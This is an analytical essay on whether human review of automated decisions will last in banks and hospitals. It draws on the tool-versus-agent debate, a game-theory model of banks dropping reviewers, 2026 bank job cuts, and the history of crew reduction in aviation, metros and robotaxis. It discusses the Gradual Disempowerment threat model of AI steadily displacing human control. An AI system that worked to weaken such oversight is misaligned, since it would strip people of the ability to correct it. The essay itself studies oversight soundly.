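The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task better than people. One limit he sees to automation is comparative advantage, which can make it efficient to give people the tasks at which they are least far behind, just as a country may import goods it could make more efficiently itself. That might leave people with some work, but it gives a bank no particular reason to keep them in lending. His other two limits, preference and moral limits, concern how a task is done as well as the result.

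A preference limit applies when people want a human to do something. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet chess between humans is as popular as ever because spectators care about who is playing. In medicine, people often want empathy. Susskind distinguishes understanding what someone feels, which AI can already do well, from feeling it too, which he thinks would require a conscious machine. A dying patient may want someone who feels it too.

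A moral limit on automation exists where people believe a human ought to do the task. Some think only humans can make moral judgements or bear responsibility for them. Others think that when one person judges another, it matters that both are human.

Susskind doubts that these limits will hold everywhere. Tastes change, and few people would insist on a human doctor if a machine's diagnoses were sufficiently better. A moral limit is secure only if it does not depend on results. For example, if someone wants human judges because they explain their reasons, an AI that explained its reasons better would remove that objection to AI judges.

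Neither limit applies well to routine prescription refills. Most patients want the right drug quickly and safely, and many would rather not wait for a doctor. A patient might value talking with her doctor, but she can do that without the doctor approving each refill. Any case for requiring the doctor's approval therefore has to rest on safety, and better evidence that automated refills are safe could defeat it.

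The case for keeping a person in the decision is much stronger in criminal sentencing, because a sentence expresses a community's judgement of a person as well as setting a prison term. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, but not to let it determine the sentence. Results still matter to some extent. If human judges gave longer sentences to defendants of one race and an AI did not, supporters of human sentencing would have to decide how much of that injustice to accept.

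End-of-life care falls between these examples because it combines several tasks. An AI might adjust pain relief better than a nurse, and a patient in pain would have good reason to want it to. But she might want a person to keep her company or help her decide whether to stop treatment. A hospital could fully automate pain relief and keep people for the other tasks, so the limit on automation would protect particular conversations more than whole jobs.

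A limit based on customers' preferences and a moral limit also support different laws. If some customers merely prefer a human, banks can offer one to those who ask and let the one in five British adults willing to use a fully autonomous system do so. Article 22 is closer to this view, because it lets people consent to an automated decision. A moral limit would rule out the automated decision even with consent. Most people who object to AI judges would still object if a defendant preferred one that was likely to be lenient.

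### How long a legal plateau could last

A law can keep partial automation in place more firmly than a firm's own policy, because no single bank or hospital can decide to remove the person from the decision. But partial automation is then only as stable as the law, and recent changes have gone in both directions. Britain relaxed its rules and the EU postponed Article 14, while the SCHUFA ruling made Article 22 stricter without a parliamentary vote and several American states added requirements for insurers.

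None of these changes seems to have followed from measurements of how well human reviewers perform. British ministers wanted to make data rules easier for business, the EU's standards were late, and American legislators were responding to anger about refused claims. The law is therefore hard to predict from the progress of AI. Better AI makes a required reviewer look more wasteful and gives firms a stronger reason to lobby against the requirement, but one well-publicised failure could produce a stricter law within months.

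The requirements most likely to last are probably those that do not depend on the AI being worse than a person. A rule that doctors must approve refills is based on safety, so a legislature could drop it once there was good enough evidence that the AI was safe. Utah has already waived such rules for one company without repealing them. A rule that judges must pass sentence has support beyond concerns about the AI's performance. The limits on insurers may also last, because many patients distrust the insurer's motives as well as its software. A more accurate AI would not reassure someone who thinks the insurer has set it up to save money.

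Even if a law requiring a person to make the decision lasts, it may preserve less human judgement than its supporters expect. As AI improves, an insurer may give its doctors more refusals to sign and less time for each. A doctor who studies 20 files a day and one who signs 2,000 would both appear in the records as the person who decided, and a regulator could tell them apart only by examining how they work.

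## Competitive pressure to remove the person

Several writers think partial automation is unstable because a bank or hospital with good reasons to keep a person in each decision may still remove that person to avoid losing business to faster or cheaper competitors. For example, a bank that wants to keep its credit officers may be unable to afford them once its rivals have cut theirs.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

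In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. He called this tool AI, as opposed to agent AI, which carries out the action itself. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that relying on tools would be a "highly unstable equilibrium", because people who used agents would outcompete those who used tools.

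Part of the argument is that a person can become the slowest step in a process once AI speeds up the rest. Suppose a loan assessment takes ten hours, nine for the paperwork and one for the credit officer's decision. Removing the officer would save 10% of the time. If an AI does the paperwork in one minute, removing her cuts the total from 61 minutes to one, even though she works as fast as before. Branwen adds that a firm might accept an AI that is worse than a person in many respects if it is sufficiently faster or cheaper.

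Branwen also cites advanced chess, in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

The argument about speed is most convincing where the fastest firm wins, as in automated trading. But an electrician who needs a van next month will probably choose a lender by its interest rate, and an hour of a loan officer's time adds little to the rate on a £20,000 loan.

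Branwen also argues that agents give better answers because they can choose what to find out. A tool has to work with the electrician's file as it is, whereas an agent can notice the gap in income and ask for an explanation. An agent can also choose only to advise, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when to only advise, and supervisors doubt that it has.

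The argument is also stronger for having AI investigate than for having it decide. A bank can let an agent gather evidence freely and still have an officer approve the loan. Most British financial firms seem to have done something similar, since they use agents mainly to support people's decisions. Branwen was right that firms would want agents, but most have not yet removed the person. Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption, "but the pressure will always be there".

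### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from firms to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without them. If AI replaces people in one role after another, institutions lose that reason to serve them. This can happen without any AI seizing power. A company that insists on strict human oversight falls behind one that gives AI more control, and those who resist the pressure are eventually replaced by those who do not.

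Human skill may decline before the AI is ready. If a bank expects to automate lending in five years, it has little reason to train credit officers, and graduates have little reason to enter the profession. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. The remaining officers may then become worse at checking the AI, which strengthens the case for removing them.

Competition can also weaken the rules. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of that profit on lobbying, and they gain more by getting around the rules that cost them more. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence, including requirements for human oversight, to be mostly stopgaps whose success depends on international coordination.

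Banks and hospitals already have to follow rules on accountability, data and medical devices when they use AI, and some of these rules make AI harder to use than human staff. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum" while employers of people face taxes and safety rules, which fits regulated sectors poorly.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. But even if models stopped improving tomorrow, the pressure might not ease quickly, because firms could go on removing people for years as they caught up with what existing models can do.

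### A game between two banks

Competition can remove human review even when everyone involved would prefer to keep it. Suppose two banks use AI agents to open accounts and employ people to review the agents' decisions. Dropping the review saves a bank £3 million a year but lets in more fraudsters, which creates an expected loss of £4 million a year. The banks split this loss equally, whichever of them caused it.

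Britain has a similar arrangement for payments that fraudsters trick customers into sending. Since October 2024, the sending and receiving banks have generally each paid half of the customer's refund.

If only Bank A drops its review, it saves 3 but bears 2 of the loss, so it gains 1, while Bank B loses 2. If both drop their reviews, each saves 3 but bears 2 from its own fraudsters and 2 from the other bank's, for a net result of −1. The table lists Bank A's result first.

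| | Bank B keeps review | Bank B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A keeps review | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Bank A drops review | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Bank A does better by dropping its review whatever Bank B does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if Bank B keeps its review, and −1 instead of −2 if Bank B drops it. The same is true of Bank B, so both drop their reviews and get −1, although both would have got 0 by keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the banks can end up in it without misjudging the risk or being careless.

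A supervisor can prevent this outcome with an expected penalty above 1, because dropping review gains each bank exactly 1. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a supervisor that catches one offender in ten needs a fine above 10. Both banks benefit from this threat, since each ends at 0 and neither pays the fine. A bank might therefore support a rule that also binds its rivals, even if it would never keep review voluntarily. Making each bank pay for all the fraud it lets in would also work, because dropping review would then cost it 4 to save 3.

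The penalty has to apply whenever an account gets no real review, even if a reviewer signed off on it. Otherwise, a bank could give its reviewers a few seconds per account and save nearly all of the 3. The same difficulty makes voluntary cooperation fragile. Two banks that compete year after year could each keep reviewing as long as the other did, but neither can easily see whether the other's staff read the files.

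The temptation is greater in a market with more banks. If ten banks share each loss equally, a bank that drops its review bears only 0.4 of the loss of 4 and has a net gain of 2.6. The penalty then has to exceed 2.6 to deter this. If all ten banks drop their reviews, each still ends at −1.

Better AI can also make a penalty too small. Suppose review costs 3 and an improved agent lowers the expected loss from 4 to 3.5. With two banks, one that drops review saves 3 and bears only half the loss, 1.75, so it gains 1.25. A penalty of 1.2, which used to be enough, no longer deters it. Both banks would then stop reviewing even though review was still worth its cost. Once the expected loss falls below 3, the banks are better off without review, and a supervisor that raises penalties to preserve it is wasting their money, unless customers bear losses that the banks do not count.

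Sectors with no common supervisor are more exposed to this pressure. If the two banks are in different countries and each supervisor cares only about its own bank, the supervisors face the same payoffs as the banks. Enforcing review lowers the payoff to a supervisor's own bank by 1 whatever the other supervisor does, so neither enforces it. The Financial Stability Board can encourage them to act together, but the practices it recommends are not binding.

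A supervisor has power over foreign banks that want customers in its market. The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* notes that the European Banking Authority (EBA) also sets rules for American and Asian banks operating in Europe. A supervisor has less power over a rival that is not a bank, such as a general-purpose chatbot that answers questions about pensions.

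### Job cuts and warnings in 2026

In March 2026 HSBC was considering cutting about 20,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, over three to five years, according to The Straits Times' *HSBC mulls over job cuts that could impact around 20,000 roles*. It had made no final decision, and some of the reduction might come from selling businesses or not replacing people who left. HSBC's finance chief said the bank might use AI in transaction monitoring and in the teams that check customers' identities. Business Standard's *HSBC considers 20,000 job cuts as AI drives overhaul of operations* put the potential saving at 5 to 6% of annual expenses.

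Standard Chartered announced in May that it would cut more than 15% of its 52,271 corporate function jobs by 2030, or over 7,800 jobs. Corporate functions include risk management and compliance, as Choudhury, Wee and Wong report in *StanChart planning to lay off thousands of support staff amid AI push*. The bank's chief executive, Bill Winters, caused an outcry when he said the plan would in some cases replace "lower-value human capital". Hong Kong's banking regulator asked the bank whether it was using AI as a cover for layoffs, according to 凤凰网's *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026).

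In October Barclays said its restructuring would remove about 5,000 jobs this year, as Mawson (2026) reports in *Barclays calls AI 'icing on the cake' as it culls jobs*. These announcements could reflect the two-bank game, but banks would also cut jobs at about the same time if each had independently found that the same new tools saved money. Some of the cuts may have little to do with AI, as the Barclays remark suggests.

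The plans also do not show how many of the departing staff review AI decisions. A bank could cut the staff who prepare files and keep everyone who approves them. Total headcount shows little about this either. HSBC's headcount fell by 5,143 in the 18 months to June 2026, according to 星島頭條's *滙控香港年半大減逾千人手 英國減幅更達10%* (2026), during a restructuring that also involved selling and closing businesses. Winters says Standard Chartered automated about 25,000 jobs over 11 years while its workforce stayed at about 100,000, because it created other jobs.

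Supervisors have warned banks against automating too much. An EBA official told The Business Times that people should check AI's results at several points in credit assessment, not only at the end. A colleague of hers said the technology to fully automate identity checks already exists, but banks should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". This requirement is much weaker, because a bank could meet it with a few people watching a system that opens accounts by itself. It might therefore be compatible with most of the planned cuts.

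The Financial Stability Board also recognises in its draft practices that not adopting AI may create risks. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large financial firms, welcomed this in its July comment letter (GFMA, 2026). The concern is reasonable, since a bank without AI might miss fraud that its rivals catch. But it does not justify removing human reviewers, because a bank can adopt AI and keep them.

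The same letter asked the Board to avoid language that could require human oversight in every case, and suggested that automated monitoring might be enough for low-risk uses. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this kind of lobbying. The lobbying did not fully succeed, because the final practices called for more human involvement where risks are higher.

### The case for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They treat inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to adopt those products as separate steps. Adoption is slow because people have to change their habits, companies have to reorganise and governments have to change their laws. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around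 production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. For example, the sepsis model that performed so badly in American hospitals included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics among its inputs. It looked accurate in testing partly because doctors had already spotted the illness.

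Slow adoption can still lead to a full switch, as it eventually did when factories moved to electricity. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show AI is continuous with past technologies. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, partial automation could last a long time in hospitals and banks and still be temporary.

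*AI as Normal Technology* also agrees with Branwen about the weakness of having a person approve every action. It expects that in most cases she will either become a rubber stamp or lose out to "a less safe solution". It argues that people can keep control by other means, such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs, and that a growing share of jobs will consist of this work. A bank run this way could fully automate individual loan decisions, so the paper's defence of human control over AI does not extend to keeping a credit officer who approves each application.

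Narayanan and Kapoor do not think competition has to make AI less safe. Meatpackers, mines and steamboat companies once competed by neglecting safety, and they argue that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the cost of the harm. The penalty in the two-bank game works the same way.

They accept that this is harder when nobody can trace the harm to its cause. Investigators can usually connect a transport accident to a faulty product, but researchers still disagree about what harm social media feeds have done. A wrongful loan refusal is more like the social media case, because the applicant rarely learns that the bank made a mistake. A missed tumour is easier to trace, though sometimes only years later.

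### Bounded autonomy in finance

Gong (2026) argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that the most plausible near-term equilibrium in finance is "bounded autonomy". AI agents would assist staff, monitor activity and carry out some actions within limits, while people approved decisions with serious consequences. Gong expects this because fund managers have legal duties to their clients, regulators need to reconstruct how a firm reached a decision, and similar agents at many firms could all react to the same news at once.

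Economists normally use "equilibrium" for a situation in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour. Gong's model takes each firm's level of autonomy as given and describes how the mix of levels affects markets. It does not calculate whether a firm would profit by raising its own level, and Gong acknowledges that it is not a fully solved equilibrium model. In the two-bank game, both banks keeping their reviews is not an equilibrium without a penalty, even though it looks like a sensible settlement.

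Gong examined the share prices of 31 companies after news in early 2026 about AI that could modernise old computer code. Over the three trading days around the main event, companies that maintain such code fell about 6.4% relative to a comparison group of software and infrastructure firms, and financial companies fell about 2.6%. Gong considers this consistent with bounded autonomy, because investors seemed to expect AI to disrupt particular kinds of work without replacing banks. But investors could learn very little from news about old code about whether banks will let AI approve loans, so this is weak evidence for a plateau.

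### Capability, liability and enforcement

The disagreement depends on three assumptions, some of which the writers leave implicit.

| | Capability | Liability | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen | AI that acts will outperform people, who will add errors | Gains in speed and cost will usually outweigh the price of mistakes | Rules may delay or stop adoption, but the pressure stays |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI will be able to replace people in almost every role | Institutions will not bear the wider cost of removing people | Firms will lobby and evade, and countries will undercut each other |
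| Narayanan and Kapoor | People using AI will match AI alone in most work | Regulation can make firms pay for harm | Regulators in each sector can detect and punish unsafe firms |
| Gong | AI will help most with research and monitoring | People will stay legally responsible for major decisions | Supervisors can require approval and see what agents do |

Evidence that human review can worsen the decisions of an AI that outperforms the reviewer counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about capability. They may still be right about work other than choosing among set options.

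Who bears the loss from an AI agent's mistake varies even within one bank. If the agent wrongly approves a loan, the bank loses its own money, so it has a reason to check approvals whatever its rivals do. A wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant. Without enforcement, competition would therefore push banks to have people check approvals and let AI refuse applicants by itself. By contrast, California's law on health insurers requires a person to decide refusals but not approvals.

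## What happened in aviation, railways and driving

Airlines, railways and carmakers began automating long before banks and hospitals had AI, so their history is a useful test of whether partial automation lasts once machines can do most of the work. The outcomes differ. Manufacturers have designed almost all new airliners for two pilots since the early 1980s. Some metros run with no staff on board, while others keep a driver in trains that drive themselves. Some car developers gave up on systems that share the driving with a person and built cars that need no driver.

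### From five people in the cockpit to two

An autopilot holds an aircraft's heading, height and speed, and on a modern airliner it also follows a route that the pilots enter before departure. It does most of the flying on a typical trip. Airliners have been able to land themselves at suitably equipped airports since the 1960s, though pilots usually land by hand and almost always take off by hand. FLYER describes an Airbus test flight in which an A350 taxied, took off and landed itself while its two pilots kept their hands hovering over the controls.

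In the 1950s an airliner's cockpit could hold a captain, a copilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Better radios and navigation equipment made the last two unnecessary. The flight engineer, who looked after the engines and fuel, stayed longer. From 1948 American rules required one on every airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload in each new design, and approved the DC-9 for a crew of two.

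Pilots' unions fought the move from three-person to two-person crews. United Airlines received its first Boeing 737 in 1968 but had to fly the plane with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. When the pilots' union objected to flying a new version of the DC-9 with two pilots, President Reagan appointed a task force to decide whether two-pilot crews were safe. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) compared ten years of accidents on American passenger jets.

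| Accidents, 1971–1980 | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Turbulence injuries on the 747, which had a crew of three, explained most of the gap in the first row. The differences in the other two rows went in opposite directions, and neither was statistically significant. McLucas and colleagues concluded that the accident record did not show either crew size to be safer. They saw no safety reason to add a third person, since crews of two had by then made more than 19 million departures.

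Some of the task force's evidence favored crews of three. In 37% of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported noticing in time to avoid, the third person had seen the other aircraft first. The task force gave this little weight because the reports were voluntary and unverified. It also noticed that pilots used to crews of three tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots used to crews of two did not. Pilots' views about the right number may therefore partly reflect habit, which is relevant to the current argument about having only one pilot.

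### Why the second pilot has stayed

Airliner crews have long been shrinking, but earlier cuts removed specialists after machines had taken over their work. Supporters of single-pilot airliners present them as the next step in this trend. The second pilot, however, can do everything the first can, and is there partly to catch the first pilot's mistakes and to take over if the first pilot falls ill. To remove the second pilot safely, an airline needs something else that can do both.

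The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of two proposals: having one pilot fly during the cruise while the other rested, and having a single pilot fly the whole trip. The researchers concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that even the first arrangement was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The pilot flying alone might become ill or doze off unnoticed, would sometimes need the toilet, and would have nobody to cross-check decisions. The resting pilot might be too groggy to help straight after waking.

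Reduced crews would also create a security problem, because one person would be alone in the cockpit for hours at a time. In 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board.

According to Flight Safety Foundation, NASA and the FAA compared an ordinary crew of two with reduced-crew arrangements in a simulator to measure what human pilots contribute. The pilots coped with every failure in all the arrangements, but those flying alone reported a much heavier workload and judged their flights less safe. These results support keeping the second pilot in today's cockpits, but they provide little evidence about cockpits designed for one.

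EASA wants new cockpit technology to be proven beneficial on ordinary two-pilot flights first. This approach is cautious, but it cannot fully show how safe a flight would be with one pilot in the cockpit. An alarm that detects a sleeping pilot may work perfectly for years on flights where a second pilot is awake, but those flights would not show how well the aircraft operates when the sleeping pilot is alone in the cockpit.

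The 1981 task force could draw on experience with each crew size because airlines were already flying many jets with each. Today's regulators have no such record for single-pilot flying, because no airline flies large passenger jets with one pilot. By the rule of three, an airline would need 3 million single-pilot flights without a fatal accident to show that the rate was below one per million, which was already about the rate for American jets in the 1970s. Ruling out a rate above one in 10 million would take 30 million such flights, so as two-pilot flying becomes safer, it takes longer to prove that any alternative is equally safe.

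Manufacturers have wanted to move faster. According to Forbes BiH, Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to examine single-pilot operations, and Airbus expected the technology to be ready on some of its aircraft by 2025. A global group of planemakers urged the United Nations' aviation body to plan for one pilot at the controls during non-critical periods (Fortune, 2022). EASA has since postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

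From 29 September 2026, the US FAA withdrew exemptions that had let one person fly several models of small Cessna Citation jet designed for two pilots (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*).

Unions still oppose smaller crews, and their position has hardened. In 1981 the American pilots' union accepted that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary if conditions improved. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation now demands at least two pilots at every stage of every flight and calls any reduction "cost-cutting sold as innovation". As worded, the demand allows no exception, however strong the safety evidence.

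Airliners still have two pilots, but their automation has continued to advance, so the number of pilots is a poor measure of aviation's progress. An A350 can warn of a collision and make an emergency descent by itself, which airliners in 1981 could not.

### European levels for AI in aviation

Conventional autopilots follow rules that engineers can specify and test in advance. Systems that learn from data are harder to check, so EASA has a separate scale for AI. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators lists four levels. At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without a link to a decision. At level 1, it assists a person. At level 2, it cooperates with people and can decide or act automatically under their oversight. At level 3, it operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

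The rules are following the same order. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the first proposed regulations, published in November 2025, cover AI that assists or cooperates with people. EASA's draft guidance of June 2026 extends to level 3, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent. Cockpit products are still near the bottom of the scale. Ryan describes one that helps crews organise information and compare options, and its maker stresses that the pilot still decides.

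Aviation regulators have also taken better account of the research on human review than many financial regulators. In the same paper, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and tells authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions.

### Trains that drive themselves

Railways describe automation in five grades.

| Grade | What the train does | What staff do |
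|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing automatically | A driver drives by sight, as on a tram |
| 1 | Brakes if the driver passes a stop signal or goes too fast | A driver drives |
| 2 | Drives and stops itself between stations | A driver in the cab starts the train, usually works the doors and deals with problems |
| 3 | Runs with nobody in the cab | An attendant on board helps with doors and emergencies |
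| 4 | Runs with nobody on board | Staff watch from a control centre |

Unstaffed (Grade 4) metro lines are no longer unusual. The *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020), from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), counted 64 of them in 42 cities at the end of 2018, with 1,026 km of track. Rollingstock World reports that they had grown to 1,686 km by 2023, still only 9% of the world's metro length. Railway Pro's *Study* gives a later total of more than 2,300 km and says it could double by 2030.

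Forecasts like that deserve some caution. In 2020 UITP expected the 2018 total to triple by 2023 if confirmed projects kept to schedule, but it grew by about two-thirds. International Railway Journal reported an earlier forecast of 2,200 km by 2025, which was much closer.

Most of the growth comes from new lines. Riyadh's metro, the world's longest driverless system, now has six unstaffed lines totalling 176 km, according to Gulf News' *List*. A city building a metro from scratch has no drivers to replace, and its original design can include cameras, evacuation routes, suitable trains and glass platform doors that keep people off the track.

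Old lines are harder to convert. London's Victoria line has run at grade 2 since it opened in 1968, and its trains still have drivers. Grade 2 provides much of the benefit of automation, because computers can run trains closer together and more consistently than people can. Moving to grade 4 mainly saves drivers' wages and lets the operator add trains at short notice, but it may require new trains, platform doors and changes to old tunnels. A Transport for London document that leaked in 2020 put the cost of converting the Underground at about £7 billion and described the conversion as poor value for money.

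Whether a conversion pays off can depend on when it happens. Suppose a line employs 300 drivers at £80,000 a year each, so removing them would save £24 million a year. A £1 billion conversion would take about 42 years to pay for itself. If the trains and signals are due for replacement anyway and unstaffed running adds only £300 million, that extra cost pays for itself in under 13 years. A metro could therefore stay at grade 2 for decades and then have good reason to convert within one round of replacement. Paris did this on Line 1 by 2012 and on Line 4 about a decade later, and Community of Metros' *Research* gives Madrid's Line 6 as a current example.

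Labor agreements and job protections are part of the explanation, along with money. Paris planned wider automation as early as 1986, but the magazine *Capital* reported that managers had an unwritten agreement with the unions to automate no more than one line at a time. In the United States, transit agencies that accept federal grants must protect existing employees from being made worse off, so in practice they may have to wait for drivers to retire before removing their jobs.

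Metros also face little of the competition that can push banks to drop human review. An operator that keeps unnecessary drivers doesn't lose passengers to one that has removed them, because no rival can build a second line on the same route and charge lower fares. Metros can therefore stay at grade 2 even if drivers don't make the trains safer. The long record of unstaffed lines elsewhere suggests that drivers aren't needed for safety on a suitably equipped metro.

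### Why the middle levels of driving proved hard

At SAE levels 2 and 3, the car does some of the driving, and drivers must either watch the road throughout (level 2) or take over when the system alerts them (level 3). Both require drivers to intervene at short notice after a long period with little to do.

In about 2013, Google let employees commute in cars that could drive themselves on motorways. The employees had promised to pay attention at all times and knew that cameras were recording them. But one turned round at 65 miles an hour to look for a laptop on the back seat, others put on make-up or used their phones, and one fell asleep. John Krafcik, who later ran the project as Waymo, said in 2017 that the employees found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them.

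Google dropped the motorway feature and decided to develop cars that would never need a passenger to take over. As its system improved, drivers trusted it more and paid less attention, so further improvement would not have solved the problem until the system no longer needed them. This automation bias is unusually dangerous on a motorway, where a car covers about 29 metres every second.

Training and pay do not reliably keep people alert either. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its professional safety driver was looking at a phone. American regulators later reviewed hundreds of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, and in 2024 reported 211 frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. These crashes show drivers failing to watch the road and intervene, though not whether Autopilot is more dangerous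 than ordinary driving, because the investigation did not compare crash rates.

Carmakers nevertheless sell level 2 systems widely. Some, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, let drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads while a camera checks that they are looking ahead. The camera is a sensible response to Google's problem, although a driver can look at the road without paying attention.

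Eyes-off driving has had less success. Mercedes began selling a level 3 system in Germany in 2022 for use on certain motorways. It gives the driver about ten seconds to take over and stops the car if she doesn't. In January 2026, after weak demand, Mercedes left the feature out of its updated flagship saloon. But General Motors has announced an eyes-off system for 2028.

Level 3 also offers manufacturers little to sell for what it costs to build. The car needs much of the extra sensing and backup equipment of a driverless car, because it has to drive itself until the driver is ready to take over. Yet someone still has to sit behind the wheel, awake and sober. A private owner gains some time to read, but a taxi company gains nothing because it would still have to pay the driver.

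### The driverless record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes its cars had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
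|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts every such crash involving one of its cars, even when someone else was at fault.

Waymo produced these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal government, and it publishes the data so that others can check them. It raises the human injury crash rate to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police, which makes the comparison more favorable to Waymo. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

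The comparison covers only the kinds of places where Waymo operates. It leaves out motorways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo has also driven too few miles to show how it compares on deaths alone, since the US has roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven and Waymo has covered only a few times that distance.

The service still relies on people. When a car cannot determine what to do, it can request advice from a remote worker, but the car still does the driving. Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is more than 40 cars per worker, which would be impossible at level 3.

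Progress was also much slower than the industry had promised. General Motors planned to mass-produce cars without steering wheels by 2019. Driverless taxis now operate in several American cities, but an observer in 2020 could reasonably have concluded that driving had reached a lasting plateau at driver assistance.

### What explains the different outcomes

| | Airliners | Metros | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
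| Worst likely accident | Hundreds of deaths | Many deaths | Usually a few deaths |
| Surroundings | Open sky, with air traffic control | Closed track | Open streets in a mapped area |
| Safe response to failure | Keep flying until the aircraft can land | Brake | Pull over or stop |
| Time for a person to take over | Often minutes, sometimes seconds | Ample once the train has stopped | Seconds |
| Passengers per pilot or driver | Dozens | Hundreds | One or two |
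| Outcome | Two pilots | Unstaffed on many new lines, drivers on most old ones | No driver |

These outcomes seem to depend more on what happens when the automation fails than on how severe an accident could be. A crowded metro train can carry more people than an airliner, yet many run with no staff on board. A train can brake and wait for help. A car can usually stop too, though it may then block traffic or get hit. An aircraft has to keep flying, perhaps for hours, so somebody or something on board must be able to deal with the failure.

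A closed environment makes this easier still. Platform doors and fences prevent most of the surprises a metro train would otherwise face. Waymo partly imitated this by choosing its cities and mapping their streets, but private motorists expect their cars to work wherever they drive.

Partial automation works in cruise flight but has been troublesome in cars, partly because pilots have more time to take over. They usually have minutes to understand a fault, and they train for it in simulators. Even with that time and training, they may not recover. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France airliner disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors. The pilots misunderstood the situation, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes later with 228 people on board.

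Labor costs explain well why taxis have gone driverless. Removing a driver who costs $25 an hour would save a lone passenger up to $25 an hour, while removing a copilot who costs $200 an hour from an aircraft carrying 160 people would save each passenger $1.25 an hour. An airline might still want the savings, but a regulator has little reason to accept even a slightly higher risk of a crash in exchange.

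Metros do not fit this pattern. A driver who costs $60 an hour and carries 300 people costs each passenger 20 cents an hour, the least of the three industries, yet metros have gone furthest in removing staff. How far an industry goes seems to depend on the saving compared with the cost of removing staff safely, which is low for a new metro and high for an old one. Three industries are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

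### Where the comparison with banks and hospitals fails

Banks and hospitals could probably automate fully in less time than old metros have taken, if they wanted to. Converting an old metro involves physical changes to stations and tunnels, such as adding platform doors. A hospital has to connect and test a new system, but it doesn't need comparable construction, and a supplier can update a model for hundreds of customers at once.

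Many of their decisions can also wait. If the agent doesn't know how to treat the electrician's missing income, it can hold the application until a credit officer is free on Monday. In this respect lending is more like a metro than an aircraft. Hospitals make both kinds of decision. A doubtful retinal photograph can wait a few weeks, but a patient under anaesthetic needs decisions made immediately.

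An airline that goes from two pilots to one has to change the cockpit, the rules and its union contracts, and passengers will hear about it. Partial automation has lasted in aviation partly because everyone could see the next step. A bank, by contrast, can cut human review a little at a time by moving a threshold that no customer sees.

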